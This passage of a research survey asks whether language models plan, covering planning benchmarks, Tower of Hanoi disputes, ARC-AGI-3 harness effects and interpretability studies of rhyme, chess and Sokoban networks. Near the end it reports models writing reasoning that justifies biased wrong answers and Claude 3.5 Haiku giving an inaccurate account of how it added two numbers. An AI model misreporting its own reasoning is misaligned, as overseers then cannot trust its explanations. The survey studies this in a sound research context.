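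Approximate retrieval is harder to test than a lookup table, because the theory sets no limit on how far an answer may depart from its sources. The team also trained GPT-3 further on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with solutions. The model then solved 122 of 600 test problems, up from 6, and none of the 600 were in the training set. Kambhampati accepts that more training might improve the score, but says this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. He is right that a model could learn a shortcut this way. But if everything a model learns from examples counts as retrieval, no test score could count against the theory.

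About 39 per cent of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans didn't reach the goal even when the checker permitted illegal moves and ignored whatever a move undid. GPT-4 also solved only 106 of the 600 ordinary problems when they were written in PDDL, a formal notation for planning problems, instead of English.

The drop under renaming is harder to interpret. The team gave 50 people one ordinary problem each, and 39 solved it. Nobody tried the renamed version, with actions such as "attack" and "feast", so we don't know how much worse people would have done. In a card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised, most people fail to test a rule about letters and numbers correctly, but many succeed when a rule of the same form is about who may drink beer. We don't conclude from this that people can't reason. Similarly, a system might plan well with familiar material but lose track of unfamiliar material,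 so we learn more when it passes the renamed test than when it fails.

### The first reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes a long, hidden passage of reasoning before it answers. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested it on the same 600 problems within about a week. The table shows how many problems each model solved without a worked example.

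| Model | Ordinary names | "Attack" and "feast" | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not given |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

The team made new random names for o1-preview in case the older disguise was in the training data. The fall from 317 to 224 might mean that it was, but the problems with random names were also written in PDDL, which had halved GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, adds 200 problems about delivering packages by truck and plane. The model solved 94 per cent of them with ordinary names and 52 per cent with random ones.

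o1 wrote 224 correct plans in random strings, so familiar words can't explain them. Both papers therefore call o1 an "approximate reasoner" and earlier models "approximate retrievers". But the problems had at most five blocks, so a lookup table with blanks for the names could still have produced the same plans.

o1-preview did much worse on larger problems. It solved 26 of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, mostly the ones with the shortest solutions. The stacking rule would have solved all 110, so the model wasn't following it reliably.

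The team also made 100 small problems impossible by adding a condition to the goal that contradicted the rest. The model identified 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54 and returned an empty plan for the other 19. A system that checks its plan's outcome against the goal should detect that the plan fails. The stacking rule makes no such check. The errors suggest that o1-preview often failed to compare its plan with the goal or did so incorrectly, though they don't prove that it worked like the stacking rule.

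### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail on planning puzzles above a certain size. They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

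Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with five disks, but the models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is there. The Apple team had used a boat for three people with six or more pairs, which makes the puzzle impossible. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that the models knew the method but cut long answers short. When he asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one. He admits that he ran too few trials for a firm result. Programs for the Tower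 of Hanoi are a standard textbook exercise, so this version of the test no longer rules out memorised answers.

The Apple team revised the paper and dropped the impossible puzzles. They pointed out that models still failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the models made their first mistake at around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of space. Lawsen himself had calculated that a solution for 12 disks would fit.

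Other experiments support the Apple team on this point. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the limit of 30,000 tokens, so the limit can't explain the failures there. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had difficulty with about eight disks or more.

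But a model can have a working method and still collapse suddenly as disks are added. Suppose it gets each move right 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven, 8 per cent for eight, and about 1 in 30,000 for ten. A small, constant error rate is therefore enough to produce the collapse, though it doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) cites recent work that attributes many failures on long tasks to errors in execution rather than an inability to plan. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles, also describes a sharp collapse in the Tower of Hanoi.

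The puzzle is a poor test of planning because a simple rule solves it without any looking ahead. On every other move, the smallest disk moves one peg along, always in the same direction, going from the last peg back to the first. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk where it is. When the Apple team put a solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Their failures are therefore mainly evidence that they couldn't carry out a long procedure accurately, and success wouldn't have shown that they planned.

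River Crossing can be easy for a similar reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. Two pairs can row over, one pair can row back, and so on until everyone is across. No pair ever separates, so this routine never breaks the rule. With a boat for three, some pairs have to split up, and the solver has to take care who is left with whom. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that four and five pairs with this smaller boat were the hardest cases, although the puzzles were far shorter. A system that relied on simple routines would show this pattern, but a planner might too, since these cases really are harder.

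The settings of a test can matter as much as the puzzle. In the Apple team's version of Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy collapsed at four blocks when the model always had to pick the likeliest next token. With the usual small amount of randomness, it didn't collapse until 30 blocks. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

Models may also fail to use abilities they have. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but the measurements were inaccurate, so a good estimate took several. Most models estimated heights fairly well when that was their only task. When they also had to build the tower, they often took too few measurements and their estimates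 were much worse. A low score on the whole task therefore didn't show that a model couldn't do the parts.

### Competing with classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new and much harder problems, 45 in each of eight domains. They later extended the study to a model from 2026. The Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks. Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL and had one attempt, without tools. The researchers also ran three classical planners, which are programs built to search for plans, for up to 30 minutes per problem. Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 planning competition, did best of the three.

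| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is small, and with only one attempt per problem, differences of this size could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro even solved more Blocksworld problems with random names (39) than with ordinary ones (35). But the change since GPT-4.1 is far too large to be chance.

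The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can't have stored the answers, because the problems were new and often very large. Stored templates for small problems can't explain its score either. Even with blanks for the names, a network with a trillion parameters can't hold a complete table for more than twelve blocks. Gemini solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld problems, and it is very unlikely that so many were that small. Familiar words evidently help, but the model solved 231 problems without them. Kambhampati had proposed renaming as a way to tell retrieval from planning. By that test, retrieval as he described it in 2024 no longer explains the best results.

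A model might still recognise a familiar problem under its new names. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often did. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, from the structure of the rules alone. It regularly identified four of the eight domains and never identified the other four. Renaming reduced the number of problems it solved by seven across the four domains it identified and by seven across the four it didn't. If recognition were the main reason for its success, the drop should have been larger in the domains it didn't identify. It may have recognised more than its written reasoning mentions, but these scores don't suggest that it depended on identifying the domain.

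Simple rules remain a serious possibility, because Corrêa and colleagues accepted any plan that worked, however long. In Blocksworld, the model often adopts the stacking rule outright in its written reasoning. The models also did especially well in domains with repetitive plans. In one such domain, an agent collects spanners along a route and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems, while the best classical planner solved 38. But the agent only needs to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate, and a program that searches through many alternatives may take too long to find that solution. Gemini's higher score therefore doesn't show that it searched.

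Sokoban is a better test of look-ahead because boxes can only be pushed, never pulled. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so the solver can't clear everything out of the way and start over. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems, and 14 when the names in them were replaced with random ones, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu. This is some evidence that the model wasn't just following simple rules, but the problems had between 1 and 78 boxes, and the ones it solved may have been among the easiest.

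A test that accepted only the shortest plans would be harder to pass with simple rules. Corrêa and colleagues leave this for future work and say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding such plans.

The ban on tools also matters, because a model that can run code can write a search program or call an existing one, and the plan it returns may come entirely from that program. Feedback has a similar effect. In the 2023 study, a checker pointed out the errors in GPT-4's plans for 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed, and GPT-4 then solved 41 of them, after fewer than four rounds of corrections on average. Together, the model and checker were generating and testing plans, which is a kind of search, even if GPT-4 was only guessing. This helps a user who wants a working plan, but an examiner who wants to know whether the model itself plans is then testing a larger system.

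### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of turn-based games that come without stated rules or goals, which even a disguised Blocksworld problem provides. The player has to find out by acting what each action does and what counts as winning. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers planned to build hundreds of games that nobody had seen before, to test planning among other abilities. They also wanted to compare how many actions people and AI systems need. A player who wins by trying everything will waste a lot of actions.

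In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game and determines how much of its earlier work the model can access.

| Harness | What the model keeps from earlier turns | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it has chosen to write down | 62.7% |
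| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% |

With the Standard harness, the model is like a chess player who forgets the game after every move and has to continue from notes. The Provider Adapter lets it continue from its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's description doesn't suggest that the adapter contains knowledge of the games or evaluates moves, so it is more like a better memory than an outside planner. If so, Astra's failures with the Standard harness came at least partly from forgetting and don't show that it couldn't work out the games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

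The harness also affects comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness, which is still a large improvement. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". So the adapter raised the score more than extra reasoning did, and Astra could win nearly all the games without deliberating at length before each move.

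Stored solutions can't easily explain these results, and neither can a routine for one familiar puzzle, such as the stacking rule. Blind trial and error can't either, because Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But a new game can still consist of familiar parts, such as obstacles to get around and objects to push. The benchmark had been public for months, and a developer could have trained a model on many similar games. That model might have learned a policy for exploring unfamiliar games and exploiting whatever it finds. The policy could include planning, or it could be a large collection of useful learned responses. There is also some risk of contamination, because although ARC Prize doesn't publish the games behind these scores, it has to send them to a company's servers to test that company's model.

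ARC Prize also looked at what Astra wrote while it played. The model turned its observations into compact logical rules about how each game worked, written in its own shorthand. Rules like these describe what actions lead to, which is the first thing planning requires. We can't tell from the scores whether Astra used the rules to choose its moves or would have made the same moves without them.

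## What has been found inside networks that produce plans?

Test scores can't show whether a model chose its moves because of where they would lead. On Block's view, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on its internal processing. Planning is by definition a kind of processing, so researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it plans. If they have the model's weights, they can record every activation and change any of them, which nobody can do with a living brain, but they still have to work out what the activations mean.

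### Reading a network and changing it

One way to find out is to train a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from the activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers might record activations just before each of a thousand lines of verse begins, train the probe to predict the line's last word, and test it on new lines. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about that word.

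A probe can also succeed by computing the answer itself instead of reading it from the network, so researchers run controls, such as training the same probe on an untrained network or on the raw input. *Where's the Plan?* used ordinary prose as a control. Its probes predicted the token eight positions ahead in prose no better than a guess based on how common each token was. They did much better at predicting the final word of rhyming couplets, which was also about eight tokens away.

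Even then, the network may not use the information. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict the structure and content of a model's response, and the results were better for larger models within each family. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* argues that this isn't yet evidence of planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already have "Austin" active at the word "Texas", but it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" plays no part in that choice. Mutual information, which Yetman uses to measure what a state carries, is also symmetric. An activation and a later word carry the same amount of information about each other, so the measure can't show that one causes the other.

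The third condition for planning, that a system selects an action because of a comparison, is a causal claim. Researchers test it by intervening, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. They can set an activation to zero, replace it with its value from another text (patching), or add a pattern associated with another word (steering).

In the three-block problem, a convincing experiment would start by finding activations that represent the result of putting B on C, with A left at the bottom. The researchers would then edit this forecast so that A seemed to be in the right place, without changing the representation of the goal. If the model then put B on C first, its choice must have depended on the forecast. Changing the goal would be a weaker test, because the stacking rule also gives different moves for a different goal.

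A large intervention can push a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the model may then write gibberish. *Where's the Plan?* also points out that a pattern that researchers insert might influence the output even if the network doesn't normally use it. Suppressing a pattern that is already there helps rule this out.

### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known experiment on planning in a language model used rhyming verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

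Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise this line, starting with something sensible about hunger and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. To check, they trained an easier-to-interpret substitute for part of the network. It contains 30 million features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or sound. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.

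The team then altered these features in the original network. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words before it too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The "rabbit" features had also been promoting comparisons, which helps explain the word "like" in the original line. When the team suppressed both words and injected "green", the change worked at the line break but had no effect at any other token.

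The team injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After an opening line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence that something in the network represents the end of the line early and influences the words that lead up to it. It doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, and they can't tell whether the model didn't plan the others or their tools missed the planning. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

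The experiment also doesn't settle whether the model meets the first two conditions for planning. The model writes towards "rabbit" as a target, but the experiment doesn't show that it forecast what writing "like" would lead to, or that it compared a line ending in "rabbit" with one ending in "habit". It could have written "like" just because it had learned that "like a" often comes before an animal. Two candidates were active at once, which is consistent with a comparison, but also with two associations of different strengths.

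### The same couplet in a smaller model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the same opening line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. The model answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. But features for "habit" influenced the output only at the last word, and suppressing them didn't change the earlier words as it had in Haiku. The paper concludes that the model improvised, combining cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab". Both models completed the couplet competently, apparently by different processes, and a reader couldn't have told from the couplets which process produced which.

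The investigators counted a solution as planning when features for a later token affected the next token, at least one token in between, and whether the later token appeared at all. They applied this test to 60 short programming tasks that the model had solved, and labelled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They left 36 unclassified. In one planning case, the model computed tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. When the investigators suppressed features for the "2", the model switched to a different method and failed the tests.

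The earliest of those features was in the network's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. After so little processing, the feature seems more likely to be part of how the model interprets the problem than part of a finished plan for the formula. The criterion doesn't distinguish between the two, because disturbing either could change everything that follows.

An earlier version of the model, without training on instructions, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral numbers, it was also writing towards a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model gave the right formula. By this criterion, a model can plan and still get the answer wrong.

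### Rhymes that nobody reads

*Where's the Plan?* compared probing with patching in fourteen models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes found information about the coming rhyme at the line break. The patching experiments replaced the activations there with those from a similar line with a different rhyme, such as one ending in "fear" instead of "fright". They did the same at the rhyme word itself. The table shows how often the model switched to the new rhyme when the activations in every layer were replaced.

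| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen and Llama, the probe could read the rhyme at the line break, but changing it there had almost no effect. These models apparently retrieved the rhyme from the end of the first line when they needed it. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, as Haiku had. Around its thirtieth layer, the influence on the rhyme shifted from the rhyme word to the line break, mainly through five attention heads, which are parts of a network that copy information from one token's position to another. The figures come from only five pairs of prompts, with twenty completions each, but the gap between 67 per cent and 2 per cent is too large for the small sample to matter much.

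So probes alone would have suggested that the largest models in all three families plan their rhymes at the line break. Size doesn't explain the difference either, since the Llama model has more than twice as many parameters as the Gemma model.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more generous conclusion in *What's the plan?*, calling implicit planning "a universal mechanism" after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model from one rhyme to another by adding the average difference between activations for the two rhymes at a single token. This worked in every model when applied at the rhyme word, but at the line break it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

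But changing the activations at the rhyme word is not very different from changing the word. A model that improvised its second line and used the rhyme word only at the end would also switch to the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They gave the model only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and asked it to supply that word. For example, they tested whether a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" would still write "trick". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words had at least partly set up that rhyme.

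*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found little preparation of this kind in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen steered the largest model towards a new rhyme, and it produced one about 40 per cent of the time. They then removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, and had the model complete each with steering switched on. Steering had changed the earlier words in the line, but the model was about equally likely to reach the new rhyme from either version.

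The two results may be compatible. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced the preparation to two attention heads that contributed significantly at only a few places, usually near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found features in their larger models that prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Preparing the last two or three words could be enough to pass the test with the missing word, even if the rhyme had no influence on the rest of the line.

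### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a much shorter kind of preparation. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". Qwen-3's 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". In a similar task about dogs, models could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use the number in time to choose the verb.

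In the models that could write "an", features for "accountant" were already active before the article. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely, even in middle-sized models that had been getting the article wrong. Neither change had much effect where the right article was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

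Choosing an article to fit the coming noun is goal-directed in a small way. But it doesn't require a forecast, because a model can learn that "accountant" goes with "an" without representing what would happen if it wrote "a". Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions: an internal representation must cause the model to write a particular word, and it must shape the words before that one. Meeting these conditions shows that a target is influencing what the model writes, but they are weaker than the three conditions for planning used here.

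Evidence that a model plans a rhyme one line ahead is weak support for claims about long plans. The target in a couplet is one word, about eight tokens away, and nothing the model writes in between changes which words rhyme with "grab it". In Blocksworld, every move changes which moves are possible. Similarly, if the thief in a heist plan sets off an alarm in the second step, the plan needs a different fifth step, which the model can't get from a target word stored at the start.

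The mechanisms also seem to be specific to their tasks. The attention heads that carry rhymes in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen describe "piecemeal planning abilities", with different circuits for articles and couplets. They suggest that models learn to prepare for a word where doing so most improves their predictions.

However, these experiments could easily underestimate what current models do. Nearly all of them used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and none of those models can match the long plans that the best models of 2026 write. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why ordinary training on text does little to encourage planning. At each step the model receives the correct text so far, so if it wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model only has to predict "accountant" next. When developers reward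 a model for finished answers, it has to continue from its own mistakes. That might encourage planning, but the experiments on verse don't test whether it does.

### Looking ahead in chess

Networks that play games provide a better test of forecasting, because the rules fix what each move leads to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, with the search program switched off. The network has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Its training data came from searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it is an amortised policy like the network of Ruoss and colleagues.

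The team needed positions that would be hard to solve at a glance. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. The knight move is a blunder unless the player has already seen the rook move.

For each puzzle, the team altered the position slightly so that Leela's top move changed but the weaker network's output hardly did. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect in each puzzle from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first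 move's destination, averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

Two further interventions suggest how the network uses this information. One attention head often carries it from the third move's square to the first move's square. Cutting that single connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the team stopped these heads from computing what the piece would do after its third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. A probe also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained network.

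This satisfies the first condition much better than the rhymes do. The network represents a move that it can make only after the opponent has replied, along with some of what that move would achieve, and its current choice depends on that representation. It is less clear whether the network compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and didn't test whether the network compares lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended their work and reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also presents evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, although its behaviour varies greatly between positions.

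The team chose puzzles that favour look-ahead, so their results are weak evidence about ordinary positions. Even in puzzles, look-ahead may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined puzzles that Leela gets wrong, to see whether look-ahead fails in them or other processing overrides it. Its subtitle, "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead", gives the answer. A player may likewise see a winning sacrifice and reject it because giving up a queen usually loses. When look-ahead is overridden, the network represents what a move leads to but doesn't base its choice on it.

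The chess results show that training a network on a search program's answers can produce a network that looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues point out that this makes it more plausible that the similar network built by Ruoss and colleagues also looks ahead. That network's rating alone is not enough to show that it does.

### A plan for moving boxes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used a definition of planning very close to this report's, in which an agent has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They applied it to a network that had learned Sokoban, a box-pushing game, by trial and error over 250 million steps. The network's designers hadn't given it a simulator of the game or a search program.

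The team trained probes to predict, for every square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board directly. When the team drew the predictions as arrows, they formed connected routes from boxes to targets before the agent had made the moves.

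The routes also changed as the network worked. In one case, it began with a short route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the short route turned out to be impossible. It extended some routes forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to a search that starts from both ends. By altering the routes represented in the network, they could get the agent to form and carry out a different plan.

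Of the networks described here, this one has the strongest claim to meet all three conditions. It represents the effects of its pushes, it seems to check whether they get the boxes to their targets, and its moves depend on the result. The evidence for the second condition is the weakest, since it comes mainly from watching routes appear and change. Even if these changes are a series of corrections by learned rules, a rule that removes a route because a box can't reach its target that way already compares an outcome with a goal.

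This network is very different from a language model. Sokoban is played on an eight-by-eight grid, and the network's memory has the same shape, so a map is a natural way for it to store a plan. The result shows that a network can learn to plan without being programmed to, which the redescription fallacy would lead people to deny. It doesn't show whether a language model has a plan for a robbery, or where it would store one.

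### How much can happen before the next token?

The Sokoban network runs its layers three times before each move and keeps its memory between moves, and it plays better if it gets extra time to compute. A language model can't rerun its layers within a single token. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 80 layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers below it. If every step of a calculation depends on the one before, the calculation has to fit into those 80 layers. Making each layer larger doesn't allow more steps in sequence. A longer prompt doesn't either, because a layer can read other positions only through the output of the layer below.

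This limits the number of sequential steps, but a network can do many computations in parallel. Adding 64 numbers one at a time takes 63 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, takes only six rounds. A network might use a similar trick to work out the combined effect of many moves.

Writing removes the limit, because each new token is fed back in at the bottom layer. A result from the eightieth layer can then start another 80 layers of calculation, so about 8,000 layers can run one after another over 100 tokens. But only the token itself returns to the bottom, and because Llama has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, each one carries at most 17 bits. Lower layers can't use the activations that higher layers produced for earlier tokens, although higher layers still can, so a long calculation has to pass through what the model writes.

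Maar and colleagues mention an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own. This is convincing for problems of unlimited size, since a fixed amount of work can't solve them all, but it doesn't rule out planning on a small scale. Leela's 15 layers are enough to take account of a move after the opponent's reply.

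The limit matters most for the first move. When a model writes a plan without written reasoning, it can use the moves it has already written to work out the next one, but it has no such help with the first. To avoid putting B on C too early, it must either work out in one pass that this would cause a problem or follow a rule that happens to avoid it. If there are dozens of blocks and the plan must be the shortest possible, one pass may not be enough to work out much of what follows.

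### Does the written reasoning produce the plan?

A model can also plan in the text it writes before it answers, provided that the comparison it writes there influences its move. Researchers can test this without a probe by editing the text. Suppose the model has written that putting B on C would leave A at the bottom. If researchers change the sentence to say that A would end up at the top, and the model then moves B, the written forecast has affected its choice.

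If an answer takes more successive steps than the network's layers allow, and the model gets it right only after writing those steps out, some of the calculation must have relied on the text. The network needn't use the words according to their ordinary meaning, though. This might explain the evidence, cited by Millière and Buckner, that training on nonsensical steps can improve performance.

In other cases, the model settles on its answer first. In experiments described by Maar and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues biased models towards incorrect answers, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. Later work found the same in newer reasoning models. Maar and colleagues point out that such a model must have had the answer before it began to write, and they count this as implicit planning because the steps lead up to that answer. So written reasoning that doesn't produce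 the answer may still be evidence of a target in the activations. As with the rabbit, a model can write towards a target without forecasting what each step would lead to.

A model's later account of its method is even less reliable. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. Inside the network, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people, but learned to add in some other way. Haiku gave the explanation after answering, so the example doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer has no effect on it.

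Writing out steps may help with some parts of planning more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates what it calls operational ability from "structural enumeration", the ability to explore the many combinations of states that a problem allows. In its statistical analysis of planning tests, larger models and models that wrote out their steps had better operational ability. Neither size nor written steps helped much with structural enumeration, and one form of written working seemed to make it worse. If this analysis is right, a model that writes a long passage of reasoning hasn't necessarily searched through more alternatives. But this finding is itself an inference from test performance to process, so it needs the same caution as any other.

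Written reasoning can also produce the answer without being planning. When Gemini 3.1 Pro adopts the stacking rule in its reasoning, every move may depend on what it has just written, so changing a line would change the plan. But a model can apply that rule without forecasting or comparing anything.
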